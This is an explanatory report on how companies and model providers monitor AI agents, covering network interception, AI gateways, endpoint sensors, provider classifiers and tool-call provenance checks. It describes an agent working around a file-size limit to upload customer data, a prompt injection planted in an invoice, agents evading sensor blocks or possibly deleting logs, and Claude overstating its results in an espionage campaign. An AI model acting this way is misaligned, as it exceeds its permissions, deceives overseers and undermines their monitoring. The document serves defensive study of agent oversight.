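A middlebox that decrypts an ordinary web user's traffic can record the pages and forms the person opened, but an analyst has to guess why they opened them. An agent sends much of the context for its actions over the network. With a harness like Codex, a single decrypted request to the model provider can contain the user's instructions, documents the agent has read, such as invoices, and the results of its earlier tool calls.

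Decryption makes the three versions of the upload much easier to tell apart. In the backup case, the decrypted request contains a message from the user asking for a backup. In the planted instruction case, it contains no such message, but one of the invoices names the storage service. In the workaround case, an error about the file's size comes just before the upload. This evidence is still circumstantial. If one run contained both the planted line and the size error, the text would fit both explanations, and someone would have to re-run the agent without the line or without the error to find out which one led to the upload.

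In Codex, the full reasoning stays encrypted even after the middlebox removes the TLS encryption, so the middlebox can read only a summary of it.

Interception also has practical problems with agents. Many programs keep their own list of trusted root certificates instead of using the machine's, so updating only the machine's list will cause connection errors. An agent may start a fresh container (an isolated environment with its own files) for each task, and each container needs the root certificate too. A person who gets a certificate error can call the IT department, but an agent trying to finish a job might turn certificate checking off, much as the invoice agent went around the file limit. Its later connections would then accept an impostor too.

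Warnings have a similar weakness. Waked and colleagues found that two products, from Sophos and Trend Micro, responded to a faulty certificate with an error page that let the user continue anyway. They considered this risky because users may not understand what they are accepting. An agent operating a browser could click through the same page without any person reading the warning.

### Gateways that the agent connects to on purpose

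A company that mainly wants to see what its agents send to models can run an AI gateway, a server that receives model requests, records or filters them, and forwards them to the provider. The administrator enters the gateway's address in the harness's settings in place of the provider's. The harness then connects to the gateway under the gateway's own name and checks its certificate in the normal way. Because the gateway doesn't impersonate another server, the machine doesn't need a root certificate that can be used to sign certificates for any site.

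The harness still can't check the provider's certificate, because the gateway makes the connection to the provider. If the gateway failed to validate that certificate, it would repeat the mistake of the worst middleboxes, but the mistake would affect only model traffic, not the rest of the network's traffic.

| Material | TLS interception | AI gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Yes, if the harness trusts the added root | Yes, from every harness set to use it |
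| Hidden reasoning | No, only what the provider returns in readable form | No, only what the provider returns in readable form |
| Tool calls and their results, as text | Yes | Yes |
| Direct traffic with remote tools | Yes | Only if the company routes those tools through it |
| Contents of the uploaded file | Yes | Only if the agent read the file into the conversation |
| Files and processes on the machine | Only what the harness reports to the model | Only what the harness reports to the model |
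| Steps inside a provider's cloud service | Only what the service returns | Only what the service returns |

In the invoice example, each method would capture only part of the event. The gateway would record a call to "upload" with a file path and a destination, along with the conversation that led to it, but not the customer records, because the harness sends the file straight to the storage service. The middlebox would capture the records as they left, but if it decrypted only that connection, it would miss the invoice and the user's request.

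A gateway or middlebox that reads the provider's replies can also stop a tool call before it runs on the machine, because the call reaches the harness in a reply that the device can hold back. This works only if the device detects a bad call in time, and delaying every reply would slow the agent down.

Like the firewall, both methods miss connections made by tools that the provider hosts. They can also miss tools that run on the agent's own machine, which may send no packets. If the whole agent runs in a vendor's cloud, the company may see only the browser session in which an employee started it. A gateway also misses traffic from any agent that connects directly to a provider. The company can prevent such connections with a firewall rule like the one that restricts the invoice agent, allowing only the gateway to reach the providers' addresses.

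### One device with everyone's plaintext

Decrypting traffic in the middle gathers sensitive data in one place. A middlebox handles the passwords, session cookies and API keys in every connection it decrypts. An AI gateway handles a narrower range of traffic, but the prompts passing through it may include source code, contracts and whatever else the agents have read. Many gateways also hold the company's keys for the model providers. This keeps the keys off the agents' machines, where a misled agent could leak them, but an intruder who takes over the gateway gets them all.

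The middlebox's signing key is a greater danger, because it can be used to sign a certificate for any website. In the 2018 tests, nine of the 13 products stored this key unencrypted, and on seven of those any program running on the device could read it, even without administrator rights. The risk can remain after the middlebox is removed. Berbecaru and colleagues note that its root certificate can stay on clients after the product stops working, and that such certificates may be valid for around ten years.

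A gateway has no such key if it uses an ordinary certificate for its own name, so the main concern is its logs. Suppose the invoice agent reads the customer list into its conversation in round 10 of 100. Each of the next 90 requests then contains the list, and a gateway that logs full requests will store 90 copies. Logging only what is new in each request would leave one copy, which still needs as much protection as the original file.

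## Records from the machine the agent runs on

A program holds data in readable form before encrypting it, so software on the same machine can copy what the invoice agent sends to the model. Unlike a middlebox, this software doesn't need to pose as the server. The harness still checks the provider's certificate itself, so the connection stays as secure as it was.

This advantage grew as encryption spread and disrupted companies' network monitoring. *Effects of Pervasive Encryption on Operators* (Moriarty and Morton, 2018) surveys that disruption in detail. Records from the machine also show more clearly who did what. A firewall can log that a laptop sent half a megabyte to a storage service, while software on the laptop can log which program sent it, under whose account, and which file the program had just opened. A White House memorandum (2021) called for a central programme to give the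 US government this kind of visibility across federal computers.

### Endpoint detection and response

Security engineers call a laptop, server or phone an endpoint, and the standard product for monitoring one is endpoint detection and response (EDR). It consists of a sensor on each machine and a server that analyses what the sensors send. The sensor logs process starts, file access and network connections, each as a subject, an operation and an object, as Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Are we there yet?*, describe. Every process has a parent that started it, so the process starts form a tree. For the invoice agent's upload, the log would look roughly like this:

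| Subject | Operation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | starts | Shell |
| Shell | starts | Upload program |
| Upload program | reads | Customer file |
| Upload program | connects to | Storage service |

The server checks these events using hand-written rules or a machine-learning model. A single event, such as an unfamiliar program reading the browser's saved passwords, can trigger an alert. Other alerts require a sequence of events, such as a program downloading a file, running it and then connecting to an unknown address. Some newer products also link two processes if one read a file that the other wrote.

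Dong and colleagues interviewed ten security managers, who all thought these newer products were more effective than conventional EDR. All ten also complained about the load that sensors put on machines, and seven complained about false alarms. Auditd, a common Linux logging tool, can increase a program's running time by as much as 821%.

One way to cut false alarms is to sort alerts by the command that started the process. *Carbon Filter* (2024) does this, based on the prediction that a handful of command lines cause a large share of false alarms. This probably works less well for agents, because a model may write a slightly different command every time.

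### Harmless agents that look like intruders

EDR rules detect behavior typical of attackers, and coding agents now do many of the same things. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports a week of data from the security company's Windows sensors in June 2026. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of blocks on activity that agents had started, counted by the number of machines affected. Many of these blocks involved a popular add-on that lets agents operate a browser. The add-on decrypts data the browser has stored, as a password thief would do first. Sophos judged the example it examined almost certainly benign, but thought the rule should have fired.

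In another case, Codex tried to download a Python installer from Python's official website, and the sensor blocked the built-in Windows tool it was using. Codex tried several variations, and about ten minutes after the first attempt it switched to a second tool, which the sensor also blocked. Switching methods after being blocked used to be a good sign of a human intruder, because simple malicious scripts don't do it, but now it may only mean that an agent is trying to finish an ordinary job.

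Elastic, another security company, describes an even less clear case from July 2026. On a developer's Mac, programs started by Claude Code logged in to a web page through a free tunnelling service and fetched spending figures. They also made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet and installed a background job to keep it reachable. A developer who wanted to check a dashboard from elsewhere might ask for this, and an intruder who wanted lasting access might do the same. Elastic's analysts had several days of records from the machine but still advised writing down both explanations.

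Neither company gives a false-alarm rate, since neither reports how many agent sessions produced no alert. Their examples show that even a detailed record of processes and files can leave the purpose of the activity unclear. The developer's instructions to Claude Code would have been better evidence of purpose than another week of process logs.

### Joining prompts to system events

A log from the harness might record that the agent ran a script successfully, but not that the script started three other programs and sent a file somewhere. The AgentSight system, by Zheng and colleagues, is designed to close this gap by recording both the conversation and the system events from outside the agent's code.

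It relies on eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small monitoring programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must go through the kernel to open a file, start a process or use the network. An eBPF program runs each time a chosen event occurs. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that before loading an eBPF program, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't access memory unsafely. The agent needs no changes. But eBPF programs record operations and can't interpret a prompt. Tigera's *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents* acknowledges this limit, though it recommends the approach.

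AgentSight attaches to the functions that the harness uses to encrypt and decrypt its traffic, and copies the prompts and replies while they are readable. It separately records process starts, file access and connections by the agent and any process descended from it.

It then joins the streams using three clues. The first is ancestry, or whether the process descends from the agent. The second is timing, with a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model replies. The third is matching arguments, such as a file name or web address that appears in both the reply and a system event. In the invoice example, the model's reply names the customer file and the storage service. A moment later, a descendant of the harness opens that file and connects to that service, so all three clues link the reply to these events.

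Finally, AgentSight gives the joined record to a second language model and instructs it to act as a security analyst. The model returns a written explanation and a confidence score. With a harness like Codex, the record would still lack the agent's full reasoning, which stays encrypted.

### Overhead, and one caught injection

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three programming tasks, running each task three times with the monitor and three times without. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later measured the slowdown on similar tasks, with five runs each and a newer model.

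| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown | Slowdown measured by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling code | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The mean slowdown is 2.9% in both tests. The figures for single tasks are less reliable. For example, the 4.9% slowdown on one task in the first test amounts to only 1.1 seconds, and a slightly longer reply from the model could cause that. Still, the slowdown is clearly far below Auditd's worst case.

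To test detection, Zheng and colleagues told an agent to download and build a software project. The project's instructions pointed to a web page where a hidden prompt made the agent read the machine's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server, as if this were part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the record a high attack score because the agent's actions made no sense given its stated goal.

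Two other cases concerned wasted effort. In one, an agent kept repeating a failed web search, and in the other, a team of six agents held each other up by locking files. These are all case studies, so they show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't report what share of attacks it catches or how often it raises a false alarm. Without both rates, a company can't estimate whether half its alerts would be real or 1 in 112.

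### Actions that outlast the agent

AgentSight can miss actions that an agent schedules for later. Suppose the user asks the invoice agent for a nightly backup, and the agent writes an upload script and schedules it for 2 a.m. Hours later, the operating system's scheduler starts the upload. AgentSight would record the scheduling but miss the upload, because the upload process doesn't descend from the agent and starts far outside the half-second window.

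Bao and colleagues built AgentLoupe, which labels the processes, files and connections involved in an agent's activity so that they can be traced back to a prompt. If another process opens a labelled file, even much later, it takes on the label. In two staged attacks, AgentLoupe traced a delayed connection back to the request behind it, and linked a command in one session to an instruction that an earlier session had left in a file. It slowed the test tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%.

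Labels can also spread too far. If the agent edits a shared settings file, every program that reads the file could inherit the label, including programs unrelated to invoices. AgentLoupe has rules to limit this, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how often it labels the wrong things or loses a real connection.

Cui and colleagues' system, Agent-Warden, also tracks influence through processes and files, and slowed its test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. It doesn't read prompts, and Cui and colleagues don't try to infer intent from its records. A label can show that an agent's activity led to the 2 a.m. upload, but not whether anyone had asked for the backup.

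### A large deployment at Uber

The best evidence on how often such monitoring is right comes from Uber. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a system that ran there for more than ten months and came to cover over 7,200 machines and 10,000 agent sessions a day. Once an hour, its sensor reads the records that coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code keep on the employee's laptop, without using the kernel. It reconstructs each session from the user's prompt, the agent's recorded reasoning and its tool calls. One language model screens the sessions, and another investigates the suspicious ones with access to company policies, the tools' source code and descriptions of known attacks.

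On a benchmark of 302 tasks, ADR caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. When the researchers skipped the first screening and investigated every task in full, ADR caught about 80% of the attacks but raised two false alarms.

Even with no false alarms on 260 tasks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 in 87 (at 95% confidence), or about 115 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. In actual use, analysts judged 49% of the alerts they reviewed to be false. Another 17% were correct but harmless, mostly from Uber's own security testers, and 34% were real problems.

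That is far better than 1 in 112, but the most frequent real problem was exposed credentials, such as a password that an employee or agent had sent outside the company. These leaks were fairly common, and recognising one doesn't require knowing anyone's motive. Other kinds of attack were extremely rare at Uber, so the 34% is weak evidence of how well ADR finds a planted instruction.

The hourly schedule also meant that many credentials had already left the company by the time an alert arrived. Uber therefore added a simpler check that looks for credentials in a prompt and can block the prompt before the tool sends it. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real.

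### The three uploads on the machine

In the invoice example, the upload produces the same system events whether the agent is making a backup, following a planted instruction or working around a tool error. The agent opens the invoices in all three cases, and an ordinary sensor records that a process read an invoice but not the text inside it, so it would miss a planted instruction. In the workaround case, the log might show the reconciliation tool exiting with an error shortly before the upload, but an agent making a backup could also run into an unrelated error.

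Joining these events to the prompts may show whether the user asked for a backup, which would separate the first two cases, as decrypted traffic can. The evidence would be weaker if the user asked for a backup without saying where to put it, and the planted line supplied only the destination.

The workaround is harder to detect. AgentSight's second model detected the staged injection because it didn't match the stated task, whereas the upload does help to reconcile the invoices. To flag the upload, a monitor would need the rule that customer data must stay inside the company. On the Uber benchmark, ADR caught only one of the five attacks that abused or exceeded an agent's permissions, the category closest to this case. That is consistent with the workaround being hard to detect, though five attacks is a very small sample.

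An AI gateway also records the conversation, so much of this evidence is available without a sensor on the machine. The sensor adds a record of what a tool call did. If the agent runs a shell script named "reconcile" that uploads the customer file, the system events will include the upload, even though the conversation may not.

### Agents that sensors miss

Security companies now sell products that link prompts to system events. SentinelOne, an EDR vendor, had just launched one when Alspach (2026) interviewed its chief product officer, Chris Corde, for *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'*. Corde said that conventional EDR can't see agents because they "sit inside these agent platforms", and that network gateways miss what an agent does to files.

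This is too strong as a general claim, since the sensors at Sophos and Elastic recorded plenty of what agents did. It is fairer as a claim about prompts and reasoning, which those sensors were not designed to collect. Corde also pointed to agents that run in a virtual machine on the laptop. A sensor outside the virtual machine may record it as one large program and miss the processes inside. (He added that the model is effectively embedded there too, but Claude's models run on remote servers.)

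CrowdStrike says that one large customer had approved 300 agents but found 18,000 on its machines in August 2026. Columbus (2026) reports in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* that CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without permission. The figure comes from a keynote launching a product that finds agents, and CrowdStrike did not name the customer. It is unclear whether the 300 were products or individual installations. If they were products, one approved coding tool on thousands of laptops could account for much of the gap.

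In its announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) describes agents' behaviour as "indistinguishable from legitimate user activity" and promises to trace each action back to the prompt that caused it. A longer product description (CrowdStrike, 2026) limits this tracing to "supported agents", so an unsupported agent may still leave only system events. In both texts, human analysts judge intent, at least for customers who pay for that service.

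Columbus describes a demonstration that gives a better reason to monitor the machine. In it, Claude Code installed a plugin that stole credentials whenever the agent called a tool. Nobody had manipulated the model, so a monitor that read only prompts would have found nothing wrong. CrowdStrike says its sensor caught the theft, though the example was staged and CrowdStrike chose it.

Even when an agent's actions are recorded, they can be hard to tell apart from its user's, because agents often run under an employee's account. Microsoft and others have begun to give agents their own identities, which makes the two easier to separate in a log.

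### Machines the company doesn't control

A company can put sensors only on machines it manages, which can include rented cloud servers. One kernel sensor can cover all the containers on such a server. But when a vendor runs the whole agent, the vendor controls the kernel, and the customer gets only the records the vendor chooses to share.

### Sensors within the agent's reach

The session records that ADR collects are ordinary files on the company's laptop, so an agent running under the same account may be able to edit or delete them before the next hourly collection. An agent told to free up disk space might delete old logs without trying to hide anything, for the same reason that the invoice agent worked around the size limit.

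Kernel sensors are harder for the agent to interfere with because they run outside its account. Cui and colleagues must still assume that the kernel and the program that loads their monitor are trustworthy, and that the agent has not gained kernel-level privileges. Giving the agent full administrator rights would put that assumption in doubt. Sending each record to another machine as soon as it is made protects the records already sent, and a sensor that suddenly stops reporting should raise an alarm.

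### Prompts on staff machines

Logging prompts intrudes more on staff than logging processes does. A process log might show that an employee used Claude Code for an hour. The prompts could include a draft complaint about a manager, a question about a medical condition or a customer's private details. Only one of the ten managers interviewed by Dong and colleagues named privacy as a limitation of EDR, but that was in 2023, and the products the managers discussed recorded system events.

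Uber keeps its records for 13 months. It removes passwords and similar secrets where it can and gives only security staff access. Its legal and privacy teams reviewed the system before deployment. Even with these safeguards, Uber collects prompts from thousands of people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

A company could leave the prompts on each laptop and fetch them only after a suspicious system event. It would then not collect most employees' prompts, but it would miss attacks that only the prompts reveal, and the main evidence about a misbehaving agent would remain in files that the agent might be able to change.

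## What the model provider sees through its API

The model provider receives agents' prompts because the model can't answer without them. A company that wants to read its own agents' prompts has to decrypt traffic, run a gateway or put sensors on its machines. The provider also receives prompts from all its customers, so it can notice a hundred accounts doing the same odd thing, which no single customer could.

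### What arrives with each request

An agent's request normally contains credentials that tie it to an account and the whole prompt, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool definitions and the latest tool result. The provider also has the model's full reasoning.

A middlebox could decrypt most of this too, but only the provider can compare activity across companies. Suppose someone sent invoices containing the same planted line to hundreds of businesses. Each business would see one strange invoice, but the provider could find the line in hundreds of accounts, followed each time by an upload.

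The provider still learns what an agent's action did only from what comes back to the model, and the model's own account of it may be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations that year, and Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. Claude often overstated its results, for example by reporting that it had obtained passwords that didn't work. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

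Anthropic also could not see anything the group might have done with other companies' models. The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and Anthropic could not tell from the conversations whether this was true.

### Judging a reply together with its question

Providers handle too many conversations for people to read, so they use classifiers, which are models trained to label text as harmful or harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the ones Anthropic developed to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

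In the older design, one classifier read the prompt and another read the reply without seeing the prompt. But a reply can look harmless by itself and be dangerous as an answer to a particular question. "Yes, but use twice as much of the second one" could be about a recipe or about instructions for something dangerous. The new exchange classifier reads the prompt, then checks the reply in small batches as the model writes it, taking the whole conversation into account. If it detects harm, it can cut the reply off partway.

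This cost 50% more to run, because a larger model now had to check every reply. The final version therefore has two stages. First, a probe checks every exchange using activations that Claude computes anyway, which adds almost nothing to the cost. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether to refuse. The probe can raise many false alarms because each one only uses some extra computing. The two stages also tend to make different mistakes, and in tests a probe and a separate model together caught more than either did alone.

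Anthropic measured robustness by paying people to try to get past each version. A weakness counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk weaknesses found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
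| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the first and last designs were equally robust, a gap this wide would still appear by chance about one time in seven. Nobody in the paid programme found a method that got all eight questions answered under either two-stage design. Experts outside the programme did find such methods against the earlier one, using automated tools and substantial effort.

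The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, while the system ran in the background. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system in 2025, though the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% in their own comparison.

A rate of 0.05% is one refusal in 2,000 exchanges. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught all of them, one refusal in five would be correct, which is much better than the 1 in 112 from the earlier example. This is possible partly because the classifier doesn't have to judge intent, since detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them.

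### When attackers and defenders ask for the same thing

Computer security is harder, because defenders need to do much of what attackers do. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and the testers' requests can look just like a criminal's.

In a 2026 post on Claude Fable 5, which is Claude Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, Anthropic sorts security requests into four classes. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses include developing exploits, and Anthropic planned to block these too until it could better limit access to "known good actors". Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, tend to be defensive. Benign uses include fixing known flaws.

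The invoice agent's upload could be prohibited or benign. The prohibited list includes moving stolen data off its owner's devices, even through a well-known cloud service, and the benign list includes ordinary cloud administration. Whether the data counts as stolen depends on who allowed the transfer, and the provider usually doesn't know the company's rules or who controls the storage account. Anthropic makes the same point about high-risk work, where the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

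Since its classifiers often can't establish this, Anthropic adds what it calls a safety margin. The classifiers block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including some harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which lowers the risk of helping an attacker but blocks more requests from honest security staff.

### Projects spread over many conversations

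A classifier that reads one exchange, or even one whole conversation, can also miss a harmful project because each part looks ordinary. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes such projects from direct harm, in which at least one message would serve a harmful goal by itself. It also points out that nobody can list every harmful goal in advance, so a monitor can't simply compare messages with a list. But an agent working through such a project typically takes smaller harmful steps, such as collecting passwords, several requests before the last step, so a monitor that catches one of them may still be in time to prevent the last.

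The espionage campaign was a project of this kind, in which software around Claude split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any human could type. Anthropic then spent ten days investigating the full extent of the campaign and banning accounts as it identified them. Speed alone would now be a poor sign of misuse, since an ordinary coding agent can also send hundreds of requests without a pause.

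*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that compares conversations across accounts as they happen. A standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to the group of earlier conversations it most resembles. The system keeps the most suspicious conversations in each group. If several of them have moderately high scores, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one harmful project.

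The system compares each new request with a summary of each group instead of every past conversation, which takes less computation. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor alone.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic, counting a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. When the ratio was ten to one, the new monitor caught 81–87%, and the standard one caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate.

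The advantage is real but shrinks as ordinary traffic grows, and real traffic probably contains far less than one harmful conversation in a hundred. At a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, a provider that refused every flagged conversation would interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless ones. That is too many to refuse outright, but the provider could examine flagged conversations more closely.

During two months of attempts to defeat the monitor, Brown and colleagues found that it also caught people trying to break a model's safeguards in ordinary ways, because those people tended to reuse similar attempts across accounts. The researchers still say it "does not solve" the problem. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), some of the same researchers tested an earlier monitor of this type and found that projects split into parts could often get past it.

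The test is also limited as evidence about judging intent, because the "harmful" conversations were parts of practice hacking exercises, which the researchers treated as forbidden so that they had something to detect. The monitor could detect that the pieces belonged to one hacking project, but not whether anyone had authorised it. If five employees of a security firm divided up a client's security test, their conversations might form the same pattern.

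### Checking who the user is

A conversation can't prove authorisation, so OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for evidence from outside it. In April 2026 OpenAI expanded a programme that gives vetted security workers models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the model, the user and the evidence that the user can be trusted. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

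The programme, now called Daybreak, has two levels. According to OpenAI, the lower level reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work. Individual applicants must verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. The higher level covers penetration testing and gives access to models made for security work, and only organisations can apply. Users at both levels may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

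Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels since October 2026. Individuals can get the first with a government photo ID, and may also need a live selfie. The second is for organisations that do penetration testing, and a company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The third covers tests on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Some uses stay banned for everyone, including extortion and requests with a stated malicious purpose.

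Applying for approval can work well for people with a good reason. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Claude Code blocked a request and pointed to Anthropic's application form. Helton was approved for dual-use security work a few days after registering.

These programmes check identity and authority instead of guessing at motive, which is closer to how security firms already work. It was easy for the espionage group to claim that it was testing defences. A certificate or client reference would have been harder to produce, although a state could probably fake or steal one. But approval mostly applies to a person or organisation, and the provider generally has to trust them about each job. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks won't prevent all misuse. One reason is that someone who steals a verified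 account also gets its privileges.

Verification helps even less when the agent is the problem. The invoice agent's user could be a fully vetted employee, and the agent might still obey the planted line or work around the size limit. Claude broke into real systems during the security exercises that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, and checking who had set up the exercises wouldn't have stopped it.

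### Customers whose conversations the provider deletes

To compare conversations over time, the provider has to store them. By default, OpenAI stores prompts, replies and classifier results from its API for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers can get zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or replies after processing a request (apart from images that may show child sexual abuse). Its classifiers still check each interaction, but under the ordinary version of zero retention they have no history to compare it with.

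Anthropic decided that retaining no data was too risky for its strongest models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a rule that, from 9 June 2026, required 30 days of retention even for business customers who had previously had none. The rule also applied when customers used the models through other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic argued that some attacks, such as trying hundreds of small variations of a prompt until one works, become visible only across many requests. By default, none of its staff could read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers could open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access.

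Many customers still objected, for good reasons. A law firm's prompts can include privileged documents, and a drug company's can include safety reports that only certain people may read. As Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains, a company that lets another firm store its data may also have to notify all its own customers and change their contracts. A store of prompts from thousands of companies would be a far more valuable target than any one company's gateway logs.

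### Searching for patterns without reading the conversations

Both companies have since proposed similar compromises. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing. The customer stores its own conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Automated systems search related conversations for signs of misuse. If they find any, OpenAI learns the category and severity but not the content. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversations with OpenAI to appeal.

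Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's automated systems check a moving window of recent traffic. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read anything. Anthropic also offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready.

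These designs address much of the privacy objection, because they can find a pattern without a provider's employee reading the conversations behind it. They work best when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's stolen API key, the provider should warn the bank's security team, which can check whether an employee was working at the time. The team could also find out whether anyone had approved the invoice agent's upload, which the provider can't.

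They are weaker when the customer is the attacker, since an alert sent to the customer would warn the attacker. OpenAI's version at least gives OpenAI a signal it can act on, but OpenAI would know only that a system had flagged, for example, serious hacking. It couldn't check whether the alarm was false unless the customer shared the conversations, which an honest customer might be legally unable to do.

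Projects spread across several organisations may be even harder to monitor. Their records would be in separate stores under separate keys, and neither announcement explains how the automated systems would connect them. Brown and colleagues' monitor, by contrast, depends on grouping conversations from every account.

### Encrypted processing and models with no provider

A provider could go further and make itself technically unable to read prompts, even while the model processes them. In confidential computing, the model runs in a protected part of the hardware whose memory the machine's owner can't read. A customer can use remote attestation to check which software is running there before sending any data. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, argues that such technology can support strong safety checks without routine human access to the data. For example, a classifier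 could run inside the protected area and release only a warning.

Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because the customer has approved one specific version. If the provider needs to change a classifier quickly to stop a new kind of misuse, the customer has to approve the new version or trust the provider to install it unchecked.

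None of this applies to an open-weight model that someone runs on their own hardware. No provider receives the requests, so nobody outside can classify them, compare accounts or ask for identification. A company that runs its invoice agent this way can add its own classifiers, but an attacker using the same model can leave them out. The first outsiders able to record anything may then be the operators of the systems the attacker's agent contacts.

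## Tool calls and their link to the user's request

Unlike the model provider, a company that deploys an agent usually knows who may send customer data where. The best place to apply that knowledge is the tool call, because the call describes an action before it happens and the harness can still refuse to run it.

In the invoice example, the model's request might look like this:

```
{"name": "upload",
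 "arguments": {"path": "customers.csv",
               "destination": "storage.example/inbox"}}
```

The result might read "uploaded, 500 KB". The call shows much more than a firewall records, since it includes the file name and the exact destination. But the call is the same in the backup, planted instruction and workaround cases, so a reviewer needs other information to tell them apart.

| | Backup | Planted instruction | Workaround |
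|---|---|---|---|
| Did the user ask for an upload? | Yes | No | No |
| Where did the destination come from? | The user's message | An invoice | The agent's own choice |
| Does the upload help with the user's task? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who permitted it? | The user, if the company lets them | Nobody | Nobody |

### Tools on the same machine

Agents often use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers functions, and the harness calls one by sending a structured message with the function's name and arguments. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines these messages to mean the same thing however they are sent, but the route they take determines who can record them.

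If the server is remote, the messages travel over HTTP and a firewall can at least log the connection. If the server is local, the harness starts it as a subprocess and communicates with it through standard input and output. The call never crosses the network, so no network device can record it. A local upload tool would still send packets to the storage service, but a tool that edits a local database might send none.

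An endpoint sensor may log the start of a local server without recording which function the agent called, according to *Inside the Tool Call, and Who Can See It* (2026), a blog post by Kovrr, which sells agent monitoring. The harness and an AI gateway both have the full call.

### Tracing each part of a call to its source

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) splits the comparison between a tool call and the user's request into separate checks. The tool must suit the task, so an agent told to request $30 from Daniel shouldn't call a function that sends him money. Each argument must come from something in the conversation, such as the user's message or an earlier result. The request must also have only one reasonable interpretation. If the user asks the agent to "handle" some payment requests, the agent should ask what that means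 before paying them.

In tests with 11 models, these structured checks made fewer errors than simply asking a language model whether the action matched the request. On Agent-SafetyBench, a set of simulated agent tasks, the simple method got 44.3% of the misaligned runs wrong, compared with 2.1% for the structured checks. On WorkBench, which simulates office work, the error rate was 32.4% with the simple method and 18.7% with the structured checks. The structured checks also interrupted fewer successful WorkBench runs, 13.0% compared with 31.2%.

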